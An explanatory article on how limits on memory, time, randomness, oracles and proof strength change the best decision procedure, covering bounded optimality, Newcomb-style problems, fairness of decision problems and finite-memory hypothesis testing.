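# How limits on memory, time, randomness, oracles and proof strength change which decision procedure is best

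## What is a decision procedure, and what resources can it lack?

A decision procedure is a program that takes a description of a situation, or a stream of observations, and outputs an action. A chess engine is one, and so is the software that picks a bin for each letter in a sorting office. Under the classical theory of rational choice, which Frank Ramsey and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern put into mathematical form, a procedure should pick the action with the highest expected utility, meaning the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The theory ignores the resources needed to find that action. Real programs have finite memory and time, and they may also lack a source of randomness or the axioms needed to derive the answer. Researchers study which program does best within a given limit. They have found cases where changing the limit changes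 the best policy, and cases where a stronger agent does worse than a weaker one.

The subject goes back to the economist Herbert Simon, who objected that real economic actors have limited time and ability to deliberate, and proposed studying "bounded rationality" instead of perfect rationality. In most of his own models, an agent deliberates until it finds an option that meets a preset standard. In 1971, the statistician I. J. Good distinguished "type I" rationality, which maximises expected utility while ignoring the time and effort of deliberating, from "type II", which counts them as a loss of utility. Game theorists later split over how to represent the limit. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018) describes two lines of work. One, begun by Ariel Rubinstein, subtracts from a player's utility when it uses computation. The other, begun by Abraham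 Neyman, does not penalise computation but caps the size of the player's machine.

### Actions, policies and programs

An action is a single output, such as one move in chess. A policy is a mapping from observations to actions, so a chess policy fixes a reply to every position that could come up. A program is a text that carries out a policy when a machine runs it. Judging one of these good or bad does not settle whether the others are. For example, the best chess program that fits on a small computer will still play some poor moves, and a program that avoids those moves may do worse over many games.

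*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, by Russell and Subramanian, gives the standard formal version. A policy (or "agent function") is a function f that takes everything the agent has observed up to time t and returns its action at time t. A machine M runs a program l one time step at a time, updating its internal state and emitting an action at each step. While the program is still working, the action is null, meaning the agent does nothing. Delay is therefore part of the policy. If one program finds a move in a second and another finds the same move in an hour, they carry out different policies. The same program can also carry out different policies on a fast machine and a slow one.

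Russell and Subramanian call a policy feasible for a machine M if some program on M carries it out. This is a much stricter condition than computability, which requires only that some program eventually produces the right output. A chess program that searches every line to the end of the game would eventually find the right move, but it would lose on time first. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* notes in *Computational Limits* that it is little use to spend ten minutes working out what would have been best to do ten minutes ago. The policy that is best without limits is often not feasible, so Russell and Subramanian rank programs instead and look for bounded optimality, the property of doing at least as well as any other program the same machine could run.

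### Five resources

A procedure's resource budget is the set of limits it runs under. The usual model of limited memory is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states that moves between them as inputs arrive. A driver with the memory of a four-state automaton could remember roughly whether the bridge has been slow lately, but could not count more than three slow days.

The usual measure of time is the number of steps taken by a Turing machine, Alan Turing's simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. Halpern and colleagues describe a bet in which you can either say whether a given number is prime, winning $1,000 if you are right and losing $1,000 if you are wrong, or pass and collect $1. Someone who can take only a few steps may do best to pass when the number is long, even though all they lack is the result of a calculation.

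Random bits are coin tosses that nothing in the environment can predict. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) discusses a puzzle in which Death predicts whether a traveller will be in Damascus or Aleppo and waits for him in the predicted city. If the traveller chooses by his own reasoning, or with a pseudorandom generator whose output Death can also predict, he is certain to die. If he tosses a truly random coin, he escapes half the time.

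An oracle is an imagined device that answers any question in a given class in one step, including questions no program can answer. A procedure may have access to an oracle, or may be able to ask it only a few questions. One agent in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) needs an oracle to find out whether a proof about each of its options exists. The same agent illustrates the last resource, the axioms from which a procedure may reason. It recognises a policy as good only if it can prove what the policy would lead to, so when its axioms are too weak for that proof, it can pass over a policy it was able to carry out. More time would not help, because a longer search cannot find a proof that does not exist.

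### Slow problems and impossible ones

Computer scientists measure the difficulty of a problem by how fast the work grows with the length n of the input. A program runs in polynomial time if it takes at most a constant times some fixed power of n steps, such as n² or n³. Exponential growth is much faster. For an input of length 100, n² is 10,000, while 2ⁿ is more than 10³⁰. The class P contains the problems that some program solves in polynomial time, and people often use membership in P as a rough test of whether a problem is practical to solve.

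NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a program can check in polynomial time. One example is whether there is a tour of fifty towns shorter than 2,000 kilometres. Finding such a tour may be very hard, but anyone who has one can check it by adding up the distances. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. It is the more permissive class because a program can reuse memory but not time. Many questions about whether a player can force a win in a game belong to PSPACE.

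Every problem in P is also in NP, and every problem in NP is also in PSPACE. Nobody has proved that any of these classes is larger than the one inside it, though most specialists believe they are. A problem is "complete" for a class if it belongs to the class and no other problem in the class is essentially harder. So a proof that finding the best policy is NP-complete or PSPACE-complete is strong evidence that no fast general method exists, but it doesn't rule one out.

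The problems above can all be solved given enough time, but the halting problem cannot. The problem is to determine, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Turing showed in 1936 that no program answers correctly in every case. Suppose a program H did. Then a program D could take the text of a program, use H to check whether that program halts when given its own text, and do the opposite, looping forever if H answers yes and stopping if H answers no. Given its own text, D halts exactly when H answers that it does not, so H is wrong about D. A halting oracle is an imagined device that always answers correctly. It could also determine whether a statement P is provable from some axioms, because a program that lists all proofs from those axioms and stops on reaching a proof of P halts exactly when such a proof exists.

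### What a set of axioms can prove

Peano arithmetic (PA) is a standard set of axioms for the natural numbers. It covers zero, the step from each number to the next, addition, multiplication and proof by induction. ZFC (Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice) is a much stronger system about sets, and mathematicians can carry out nearly all ordinary mathematics in it. ZFC proves that PA is consistent, meaning that PA never proves a contradiction.

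PA cannot prove its own consistency. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that this is true of any consistent system that is at least roughly as strong as PA and whose axioms a program can list. One can add the statement that PA is consistent to PA as a new axiom. The resulting system, PA+1, proves that PA is consistent but cannot prove that PA+1 is, and the step can be repeated without end. This gives a scale of proof-theoretic strength, on which one system ranks above another if it proves more, including that the weaker system is consistent.

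Löb's theorem concerns whether a system can prove that the statements it proves are true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, Martin Löb showed that Peano arithmetic (PA) proves "if P is provable in PA, then P" only when it already proves P. This is surprising because one might expect PA to prove the implication for every statement P.

Suppose PA proves □P → P, where □P means "PA proves P". By the same self-reference that Gödel used, there is a sentence L which PA proves equivalent to □L → P. The following argument can be carried out inside PA. If L is provable, then □L → P and □L are both provable, so P is provable, and by the starting assumption P holds. This establishes □L → P, which is equivalent to L. PA therefore proves L, so it also proves □L, and from the two it proves P.

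Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case of Löb's theorem. When P is a contradiction, "if P is provable, then P" is equivalent to "no contradiction is provable", which states that PA is consistent. By Löb's theorem, PA proves this only if it proves a contradiction. Löb's theorem matters for any agent that acts on proofs about its own behaviour, because such an agent cannot simply adopt the general principle that whatever it proves is true.

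### Newcomb's problem

Much of the theory concerns environments that contain a predictor, which forecasts the agent's choice and sets the payoffs accordingly. The standard case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. The agent can take only a closed box ("one-boxing") or both the closed box and an open box that holds $1,000 ("two-boxing"). The closed box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor forecast one-boxing and nothing if it forecast two-boxing. By the time the agent chooses, the predictor has filled the boxes and left. In the version Yudkowsky and Soares use, the predictor has been right 99% of the time.

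Causal decision theory (CDT) compares what each action would cause, holding fixed whatever the action cannot affect. The closed box is already full or empty, so taking both boxes yields an extra $1,000 either way, and CDT recommends two-boxing. Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks actions by how good the news would be that one had taken them. One-boxing is evidence that the box is full, and one-boxers receive $990,000 on average, compared with $11,000 for two-boxers, so EDT recommends one-boxing.

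Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, picks the policy that looks best before the agent conditions on what it has learned, and it treats the predictor's model of the agent as giving the same output as the agent. It also recommends one-boxing. UDT and EDT can recommend different actions when the agent sees something before it chooses. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer who can start a program that will cost her victim $1,000,000 unless he pays her $1,000. She starts it only if she predicts that he will pay. Once the blackmail letter has arrived, CDT and EDT both recommend paying, since $1,000 is less than $1,000,000. But UDT evaluates policies, and an agent whose policy is to refuse rarely gets the letter. If the blackmailer wrongly starts the program against refusers with probability p, refusing costs p × $1,000,000 on average, which is less than the $1,000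 payment if p is below 0.1%.

An agent that first conditions on the letter and then selects a policy will not get the intended benefit. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) therefore uses the word "updatelessness" rather than "policy selection".

### Fair problems

Defenders of CDT reply that Newcomb's problem merely rewards irrational people. Some problems do reward a bad method. For example, a predictor could pay only people who always pick the action that comes first in the alphabet, but nobody would adopt that rule for that reason. Yudkowsky and Soares, who give this example, answer that Newcomb's predictor is different because she rewards taking one box whatever the reason for it.

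A decision problem is fair, or extensional, if the payoff depends only on which action the procedure outputs, not on how the procedure computed it. Newcomb's problem is fair, at least if the predictor is equally accurate about everyone. If she misjudged long programs more often than short ones, a long program and a short one that both one-box would earn different average payoffs, so the problem would be unfair. A problem in which a mind reader gives $1,000,000 to followers of EDT, whatever they do, is also unfair.

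The definition allows some problems that look rigged. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a game that penalizes any player who takes the action that a stored copy of one particular agent would take. The payoff depends only on the action, yet that agent always loses. They admit they do not know a principled way to turn such a game into an equivalent one aimed at a different agent.

Limited resources create a different difficulty for the definition. If each step of computation reduces an agent's payoff, two programs that output the same action after different amounts of work will receive different payoffs, so the problem is not fair in the strict sense. Russell and Subramanian's set-up avoids this difficulty for time, because a late action and a prompt one already count as different outputs. It does not help with the penalties that Halpern and colleagues allow for a program's size or memory use,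 because these make the payoff depend on the program itself.

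## How should a procedure be scored when its resources are limited?

A decision procedure's score depends on what the procedure is compared with. The classical standard, perfect rationality, compares it with all policies, including those that no machine could carry out in time. Russell and Subramanian compare this standard with others that account for the computation needed to decide.

They first define the value of a policy. An environment responds to each action by moving to a new state and producing a new observation, so a policy f in an environment e generates a history of states. A utility function U assigns a number to that history, and this number is the value V(f, e). The utility function describes the designer's problem and need not appear anywhere in the program. If the designer is unsure which environment the agent will meet, the value is an average over a class E of environments,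 weighted by their probabilities p(e):

V(f, E) = Σ p(e) · V(f, e)

A perfectly rational agent has the policy with the highest V(f, E) of all policies.

Metalevel rationality, which is roughly Good's type II, compares deliberations instead. In a chess game with three minutes per move, a metalevel-rational program examines whichever lines of play lead it to the best move within three minutes. But the program also has to select those lines, which takes time and is often harder than choosing the move. A standard that ignores the time this selection takes is as unattainable as perfect rationality.

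Bounded optimality compares programs. The value V(l, M, E) of a program l on a machine M is the value of the policy that l carries out there. The program is bounded-optimal for M and E if

V(l, M, E) ≥ V(l′, M, E) for every program l′ that M can run.

Any reasoning the program does about what to think about next also runs on M and delays its actions, so the score already includes it. Since M can run only finitely many programs, at least one of them meets the standard. Russell and Subramanian give the example of a personal computer with 8 megabytes of program memory, or about 67 million bits, which can hold about two to the power of 67 million different programs. A tiny fraction of them play legal chess, and one or more of those would do best under tournament rules against a given population of grandmasters. Nobody knows which, and the definition doesn't provide a way to find out.

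### Allowing a faster machine

Strict bounded optimality is fragile. A program can lose the title because a rival saves one instruction in an inner loop, and a small change to the machine can give it back. Computer scientists met the same difficulty when they compared sorting methods, and they dealt with it by ignoring constant factors in running time. Russell and Subramanian do something similar with asymptotic bounded optimality. Let W(l, M, n) be the lowest value that program l obtains on machine M in any environment of complexity n, and let kM be the same machine running k times faster. Then l is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there are constants k and n₀ such that

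W(l, kM, n) ≥ W(l′, M, n) for every rival l′ and every n > n₀.

The same value of k has to work against all rivals. A program that meets the condition can match anything that runs on M if it is given better hardware, with no change to its design. The condition means little if k is enormous, as the two authors acknowledge.

The factor k makes the machine k times faster rather than giving the program k times longer to run. The two are equivalent for a sorting program, but an agent that trades time against quality decides when to stop, and the world keeps changing while it computes. Giving it longer would mean slowing down its whole environment, which is a less realistic comparison than a faster processor.

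The constant factor makes it possible to build a program that does well under any deadline without knowing it in advance. The program runs the best procedure for a deadline of 1 time unit, then the best for 2, 4, 8 and so on, and keeps the latest answer. If the deadline comes at time t, the first number in this list that is at least t is less than 2t, and all the runs up to and including that one take less than 4t in total. A machine four times as fast finishes them by time t. For example, suppose an agent has three rules that take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and earn 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The program runs the 2-second rule for the deadlines of 2 and 4, then the 7-second rule for the deadline of 8. These runs take 11 seconds in total, so at four times the speed the program has the 0.7 answer after 2.75 seconds, while no program on the original machine can have it before 7 seconds.

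This covers deadlines at which a signal interrupts the program. If each second of running time instead lowers the score by a fixed amount, nothing interrupts the program, so it needs extra information about when to stop. Russell and Subramanian give it a target quality, and it stops once it has an answer that good. AIXItl (Marcus Hutter's time-limited version of an idealised agent) and the logical inductor (an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements) have guarantees against much larger sets of rivals.

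### Caps and prices

Bounded optimality fixes the machine's speed and memory, and a program that fills the memory scores no lower than an equally effective one that fills half of it. Neyman likewise limits the size of a player's machine. Rubinstein instead penalizes larger machines, so a player may prefer a small machine with a slightly lower payoff.

Time can be treated as a fixed limit or as a penalty that grows with use. Russell and Subramanian consider an agent with a list of rules, each with a running time t and an expected reward q. With a known deadline, the best program is the rule with the highest q among those that finish in time. If each second reduces the reward by c, as when a taxi is waiting, the best program is the rule with the highest q − ct. Operating systems mostly use fixed limits. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, points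 out that the limits on a running process come from outside it, and that nothing in the system weighs the value of letting it continue.

A penalty for using resources can have the same effect as a cap if it rises abruptly. In one version of the primality bet, Halpern and colleagues set no penalty for a computation that finishes within 2²⁰ steps (about a million) and a penalty of 10 for a longer one. A correct answer earns 10 and passing earns 1, so a correct answer that comes late is worth 0, less than a prompt pass. A constant penalty per unit cannot always reproduce a cap. Suppose three programs use 0, 5 and 10 units of memory and earn 0, 1 and 10. Under a cap of 5 units, the middle program wins. With a penalty of p per unit, it beats the smallest program only if p is below 0.2 and the largest only if p is above 1.8, so no value of p makes it the best of the three.

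For one measure of effort, every limit does have a matching penalty per unit of effort. *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (Ortega and Braun, 2011) describes an agent that starts with default probabilities P₀(x) for its options and deliberates its way to new probabilities P(x). Its effort is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence of P from P₀, Σ P(x) log(P(x)/P₀(x)). A limit on this divergence is equivalent to a penalty of α per unit, and the best P(x) is proportional to P₀(x) · exp(U(x)/α), where U(x) is the utility of option x. If two options have utilities 1 and 0 and start at 50% each, the agent picks the better one about 73% of the time when α is 1, and more than 99.99% of the time when α is 0.1.

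This measure penalizes long searches lightly compared with the time they take. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, derive it from a random search, where it grows with the logarithm of the expected number of tries. A search that takes 1,024 tries on average scores 10 bits, and one that takes a million scores only about 20, although the nearly thousandfold difference in tries would matter to an agent with a deadline.

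Ortega and colleagues also object in general to subtracting resource costs from a score. Subtracting a cost C from a utility U gives a new function, U − C, and maximising it is another problem of perfect rationality. Solving that problem has its own cost, which should also be subtracted, and so on without end. This regress is serious if the agent itself has to maximise the score. It is harmless if a designer compares finished programs, as in Russell and Subramanian's definition, because the program never has to calculate its own score, although the designer's effort is then left uncounted.

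### Choosing a program under uncertainty

The charging approach has a general form in the "computational decision problem" of Halpern and colleagues, in which the agent chooses a program instead of an action. It is the one-player case of a theory of machine games, where every player makes such a choice. The problem has eight components. Four come from ordinary decision theory:

- a set S of states of the world
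- a set T of types, where a type is the information that the agent receives as input
- a set A of actions
- a probability distribution Pr over pairs of a state and a type

The other four bring in computation:

- a set of Turing machines from which the agent may choose
- a complexity function C(M, s, t), which gives the cost of running machine M on input t in state s
- an output function O(M, s, t), which gives the action that M outputs
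- a utility function u, which depends on the state, the type, the action and the complexity

The complexity can be running time, memory, the number of states in the machine, or even how hard it is to think of the program. The score of a machine M is its expected utility:

Σ Pr(s, t) · u(s, t, O(M, s, t), C(M, s, t))

In the primality example, the type is a number below 2⁴⁰ and the actions are "prime", "not prime" and "pass". If the agent knows the number before it picks a machine, the best machine prints the right answer in one step, without doing any arithmetic. But the agent does not know whether that machine is the one that prints "prime" or the one that prints "not prime". It may also not know how long a program that does the arithmetic would run.

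Ordinary probability theory cannot represent an agent's ignorance of what a computation would show. The number 91 is 7 × 13 in every possible state of the world, so its probability of being prime is zero, and the running time of a program on a given input is just as fixed. Halpern and colleagues therefore admit "impossible" states, in which a composite number counts as prime or a program's running time differs from its actual one. An agent two-thirds confident in a program's answer assigns probability 2/3 to the states in which the answer is right.

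As a result, this score differs from Russell and Subramanian's V, which is what a program would actually earn on average in the given environments. The score in a computational decision problem is what the agent expects the program to earn, so an agent with false beliefs about running times can choose a bad program that is optimal by this measure. The score also leaves out the computation the agent needs to form its beliefs. Halpern and Pass (2011) first set out the one-player framework in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, and they concede there that working out the probability that a machine will halt within 10,000 steps itself takes computation. *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014), the companion paper on games, makes the same concession. The regress that Ortega and colleagues describe therefore does apply to this framework, at least when an agent is supposed to use it to choose a program.

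The framework can nevertheless explain behaviour that looks irrational. Halpern and Pass consider someone who guesses a hidden bit, gains 1 for a correct guess, and loses a small amount for each piece of evidence they read. Suppose each piece is right 60% of the time and reading it subtracts 0.05. The first piece is worth reading because it raises the chance of a correct guess from 50% to 60%. Reading two more and going with the majority would raise the chance to only 64.8% and subtract another 0.1. The best policy is to read one piece and ignore the rest, which would look to an observer like a bias towards first impressions.

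### Information that saves work

In decision analysis, the value of a piece of information is the expected utility of the best choice after learning it, minus the expected utility of the best choice without it. Halpern and Pass show that this measure can go wrong when computation is limited. In their example, a safe contains a secret number between 1 and 1,000, and learning the number is worth $1,000,000. The safe's combination is a string of 40 binary digits. The standard calculation gives the first 20 digits a value of zero, because they do not change the probability of any secret number. Yet they reduce the combinations left to try from 2⁴⁰, about a trillion, to 2²⁰, about a million.

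The value of computational information is the same subtraction applied to programs. It is the expected score of the best program chosen after learning the information, minus the expected score of the best program chosen without it. Suppose there is time to try 2²⁰ combinations. Without the digits, the chance of opening the safe is 2²⁰/2⁴⁰, or about one in a million, so the best program is worth about 95 cents. With the digits, the best program is certain to succeed and is worth $1,000,000. The 20 digits are therefore worth about $999,999.

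This value rises and then falls as the budget grows. With time for only 2¹⁰ tries, the digits raise the chance of success from nearly zero to one in 1,024, so they are worth about $977. They are worth nothing if the agent has time for all 2⁴⁰ tries, because it would open the safe without them. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) instead fixes the required performance and the amount of work allowed, then measures the length of the shortest extra input that makes that performance possible. If the agent must open the safe within 2²⁰ tries, that length is roughly 20 bits.

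Halpern and Pass assume that the agent may pick a new program after it learns the digits. If it had to commit to a program beforehand, that program would need instructions for every possible message, and those instructions could take a lot of computation to run. Halpern and Pass do require this commitment when they define the value of a conversation. Suppose a correct guess at a number from 1 to 100 is worth 100. Someone who will answer seven yes-or-no questions is worth 99, because halving the range each time identifies the number. An informant who reveals the number only to a player who can factor a huge product of two primes is worth about nothing to a player with limited computing power, but 99 to one with unlimited computing power.

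### When performance profiles cross

A performance profile shows a procedure's expected payoff at every budget, while a score at one budget doesn't show how the procedure would do with more or less. In Russell and Subramanian's version, the profile gives the quality of the action that a program returns if interrupted at time t. Their profiles never fall, because their programs always keep the best answer so far. One program dominates another if its profile is at least as high at every moment. They prove that the dominating program's value is then at least as high under any distribution of deadlines.

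Often neither program dominates the other. In a hypothetical example, a quick rule takes one second and has a payoff of 6 however much time is available, while a search has a payoff of 2, 7 or 9 if it stops after 1, 10 or 100 seconds. The table gives the payoffs minus a penalty for time used, at two penalty rates.

| Program | Payoff | Net at 0.05 per second | Net at 0.5 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
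| Quick rule, 1 second | 6 | 5.95 | 5.5 |
| Search, 1 second | 2 | 1.95 | 1.5 |
| Search, 10 seconds | 7 | 6.5 | 2 |
| Search, 100 seconds | 9 | 4 | −41 |

With a time penalty of 0.05 per second, the search that stops after 10 seconds scores best. At 0.5 per second, the quick rule scores best. The full search scores best only if the penalty is below about 0.022 per second, and the quick rule scores best at any penalty above about 0.11. If time is capped but not penalized, the quick rule is best with one second and the search is best with 10 or 100. Ranking the two programs therefore requires a budget, a time penalty, or a probability distribution over budgets, in addition to their profiles.

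When scores are averaged over a distribution of budgets, a program that combines the quick rule and the search can beat both. Suppose the agent has either 1 second or 100 seconds, with equal probability, and does not know which. The quick rule earns 6 and the search earns 5.5 on average. A program that runs the quick rule first and then searches earns 6 in the short case. In the long case it has 99 seconds for the search, just too few for the best answer, so it earns 7. Its average is 6.5. On a machine 10% faster, it would do at least as well as both of the others with 1, 10 or 100 seconds, so a constant-factor speedup can remove the need to agree on a budget.

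Russell and Subramanian found a similar advantage when they simulated a mail-sorting machine that reads postcodes with neural networks. Slower networks were more accurate, but the next letter could arrive at any moment and interrupt them. At the best arrival rate, about six letters a minute, an optimised sequence of networks did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware. The gap widened as arrival times became less regular. Ortega and colleagues treat such interruption as the basic case of bounded rationality. Since their agent does not know the penalty for deliberating, it produces a series of answers, each best for a different penalty, and returns the latest when its time runs out.

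### The choice of environments

All these scores depend on the environments in the test. Suppose that in the primality bet a correct answer earns 10, a wrong one loses 10 and passing earns 1. About one number in 27 below 2⁴⁰ is prime. If the input is a random number in that range, a program that always prints "not prime" earns about 9.3 on average, and a fast, perfect algorithm would add only about 0.7. If half the inputs are prime, the program that always prints "not prime" earns 0 on average. Halpern and Pass judge that the best program the agent knows would then earn little more than 1, mostly by passing, so the same perfect algorithm would add almost 9. In the extreme case of a single known input, the best program prints a memorised answer.

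This objection also applies to perfect rationality, which depends on a class of environments and their probabilities. But limited resources make the dependence worse. Suppose a chess machine has room for only one of two opening books, each suited to a different kind of opponent. A machine with unlimited memory would store both and select one after seeing how the opponent plays. For the small machine, the better book depends on the mix of opponents. Adding new opponents to the class can therefore make the best program play worse against the old ones.

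Scoring by the worst case needs no probabilities, but it still needs a class of environments. It can also fail to distinguish between programs. If payoffs are never negative, and at every level of complexity the class includes an environment where the payoff is 0 whatever the agent does, then every program has a worst case of 0 and is technically asymptotically bounded-optimal.

Another response is to include every computable environment, as in AIXI, the idealised agent behind AIXItl. As *From Grind to Grasp* describes it, an environment whose program is ℓ bits long gets a prior weight of 2 to the power −ℓ on a fixed reference computer. The weights therefore depend on which reference computer is chosen, since a program that is short on one may be long on another. AIXI also assumes that the agent can work out the consequences of its actions without using any computation. Ortega and colleagues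 remark that for any policy one can construct an objective that it maximises. Calling a program bounded-optimal therefore means little unless one specifies the machine, the environments and the utility function.

### Charges and fairness

If using memory reduces a program's payoff, even Newcomb's problem is unfair in the strict sense, because two programs that both one-box can earn different amounts. This kind of unfairness does not favour any particular theory of rational choice.

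A useful definition of fairness would let the payoff depend only on the action and on how much the program uses of some measurable resource, such as steps or bits of memory. Two programs that act alike and use the same amount would then earn the same. This counts resource use as part of the output, much as Russell and Subramanian count a late action as a different action. Without the restriction to measurable resources, any fact about a program could count as output, and every problem would be fair, including one in which a mind reader pays programs for following EDT.

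The framework of Halpern and colleagues comes close to this, because the machine affects utility only through its output and its complexity. But they deliberately leave the complexity function open. Someone could set it to 0 for programs that follow EDT and 10 for all others, which would penalize programs for their decision theory, as the mind reader does. So the framework ensures the weaker kind of fairness only if the complexity function measures a real resource.

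Capping resources avoids the conflict. A program that exceeds the cap is excluded, and any two programs within it that carry out the same policy get the same score. The drawback is that resource use below the cap doesn't affect the score, even if one program uses a hundred times as much electricity as another.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of learning agents, is willing to leave the side effects of an agent's thinking out of its score. She thinks a theory should judge an agent by its decisions, and she defends this by appeal to the idea of a fair problem. She also has the practical reason that her agent learns mathematical facts by running many trial computations, and it could not experiment freely if each trial might change the world and so its payoff. Her theory limits the computing time available for these trials but does not deduct the time used from the agent's score.

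This is a reasonable way to compare how well agents decide. It is less suitable when someone has to pay for the electricity, or when running a computation is itself harmful, as a detailed simulation of a suffering person might be. Kosoy accepts that effects the theory ignores could be dangerous. Part of her answer is that the agent receives no observations from the outside world while it runs its experiments, so anything inside them is less likely to learn to attack the surrounding systems.

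## How does limited memory change the best policy?

An agent with unlimited memory can store every observation and interpret them all later. A finite automaton stores only its current state, so it has to discard information as observations arrive. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability either 0.6 or 0.4, each equally likely beforehand, and the agent must say which. The unlimited agent counts heads and tails, and its chance of error falls towards zero as the tosses accumulate. An automaton's chance of error levels off above zero, however many tosses it observes.

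### The lowest error with m states

In *Learning with Finite Memory*, Hellman and Cover (1970) found the exact limit on how low the error can go when memory is finite. The observations are independent draws from one of two known distributions. After each draw, an automaton with m states chooses its next state by a rule that may use random numbers but may not change over time. Each state has a fixed answer about which distribution is the source, and the error is the long-run probability that this answer is wrong.

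The likelihood ratio of an observation is its probability under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Let g be the largest likelihood ratio divided by the smallest. If the two hypotheses are equally likely at the start, the lowest achievable error is

1 / (1 + g^((m−1)/2))

For the coin, the ratio is 1.5 for heads and 2/3 for tails, so g is 1.5 / (2/3) = 2.25. The lowest error is 0.40 with two memory states, 0.31 with three, 0.17 with five and 0.04 with nine.

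*Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* (Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz, 2023) outlines the proof. Each state has a ratio, which is the share of time the automaton spends there under one hypothesis divided by the share under the other. When the states are ordered by this ratio, each ratio is at most g times the one before it, so the largest is at most g^(m−1) times the smallest. For an automaton to err with probability e under both hypotheses, the largest must be at least ((1−e)/e)² times the smallest. Setting these two bounds equal gives the formula.

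If the hypotheses have unequal prior probabilities π₀ and π₁, the lowest error is

(2√(π₀π₁g^(m−1)) − 1) / (g^(m−1) − 1)

This holds only if g^(m−1) is at least as large as the bigger prior divided by the smaller. Otherwise, the best automaton ignores the data and always chooses the more likely hypothesis. If one coin has a prior probability of 90%, an automaton with two or three states therefore can't improve on the 10% error from always choosing that coin. A fourth state lowers the error to 9.9%.

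### What the best automaton forgets

An automaton can imitate the unlimited agent by counting heads over a short run of tosses. But it must also track how many tosses it has seen, so counting over k tosses takes about k²/2 states. Ten states are enough for three tosses, and the majority of three tosses is right only 64.8% of the time, while the best ten-state automaton is right more than 97% of the time.

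That automaton moves along a line of states, one step up on heads and one step down on tails, without counting tosses. It answers "0.6" at the top and "0.4" at the bottom. At either end, it steps back on a contrary toss only with a small probability δ. With the 0.6 coin, a five-state version spends about five times as long at the top as at the bottom (1.5⁴), whatever the value of δ. A smaller δ reduces the time it spends in the middle states, where its answer is least reliable.

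The table gives the long-run error for the coin under three rules for leaving the ends.

| States | Leaves on any contrary toss | Leaves very rarely | Never leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 36.8% | 30.8% | 40.0% |
| 5 | 27.5% | 16.5% | 30.8% |
| 9 | 14.2% | 3.8% | 16.5% |

The middle column is Hellman and Cover's limit. Automata can get arbitrarily close to it, but in general none reaches it. For any positive δ, some smaller value does better, but at δ = 0 the automaton gets stuck at the first end it reaches. *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing* (Wilson, 2003) shows that getting stuck hurts performance as much as losing about half the states. A tiny δ also makes the automaton slow, which a long-run score doesn't reflect. If δ is 0.001, an automaton at the wrong end stays there for about 1,700 tosses on average before its first step back.

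The rule needs random numbers. Hellman and Cover (1971) showed in *On Memory Saved by Randomization* that for any fixed number of states, there are problems in which an automaton without random numbers does little better than guessing, while a two-state automaton with them is almost always right.

The best automaton also ignores weak evidence. Suppose there are four possible signals, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 under one hypothesis and the reverse under the other. A three-state automaton that moves on every signal has an error of at least 15.5%. If it moves only on signals 1 and 4, which are the strongest evidence, its error can fall to 5.9%, even though it ignores half of its observations. This problem has no penalty for extra observations but limits the number of states, so the automaton does better by waiting for a strong signal.

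These limits depend on counting all the memory. According to Berg and colleagues, three states are enough to make the error arbitrarily small if the rule may change over time. But an agent with such a rule needs a clock, and an automaton would need a million states just to count a million tosses itself.

The limits on error don't depend heavily on the observations coming from a fixed distribution. In *Memory Constrained Adversarial Hypothesis Testing*, Managoli and Prabhakaran (2026) let an opponent who can see the automaton's state choose the distribution of each observation from a set. The gap between their upper and lower bounds on the error is no larger than the effect of adding one state. If the opponent can set the coin's chance of heads anywhere from 0.6 to 0.7 under one hypothesis and from 0.3 to 0.4 under the other, the lowest error is the same as for the fixed coins.

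### First impressions and polarised beliefs

Wilson used the same kind of automaton to model a person who must make one decision at an unknown time. The person receives a series of signals about which of two hypotheses is true, each correct with probability ρ. After each signal, the process ends with small probability η. When it ends, the person guesses which hypothesis is true and earns 1 if the guess is right.

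Because the process ends, a best automaton exists. With three or more states and a small η, this automaton starts in the middle, moves one step per signal, and rarely leaves the end states. As η shrinks, its probability of leaving an end state also shrinks, but more slowly, so it still has time to change its answer before the decision. Its chance of being right approaches the Hellman–Cover limit.

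Each state of the five-state automaton for the coin corresponds to a degree of belief that the coin favours heads: 16.5%, 30.8%, 50%, 69.2% or 83.5%. One toss of heads in the middle state raises this from 50% to 69.2%, whereas an unlimited agent that had seen nothing else would go to 60%. In the 83.5% state, a toss of either kind usually changes nothing. The best small automaton therefore adjusts its belief too much in the middle and too little near the extremes. Rounding off the unlimited agent's beliefs would not produce this pattern.

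Psychologists have found that people give too much weight to early evidence, and Wilson's automaton does the same. With three states, the first signal takes it to one end. If each contrary signal has only a 2% chance of moving it from that end, it has an 82% chance of still being there after ten contrary signals in a row. Over a long enough series, the starting point stops mattering, but a run of signals just before the decision can still move the automaton, so it gives too much weight to the latest evidence instead.

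Wilson also uses the automaton to explain how the same evidence can make people disagree more. In a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, supporters and opponents of capital punishment read the same studies of whether it deters crime, and most became more convinced of what they already thought. Suppose two people each have four memory states, and one starts in state 2 and the other in state 3. Both receive a low signal and then two high ones. The low signal moves the first person to state 1, where he will probably ignore the two high signals. The second person drops to state 2 and then climbs to state 4.

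This depends on the order of the signals. If the low signal comes second or last, both people will probably end up in the upper half. The separation is also temporary, because over a long series the two automata spend the same share of time in each state.

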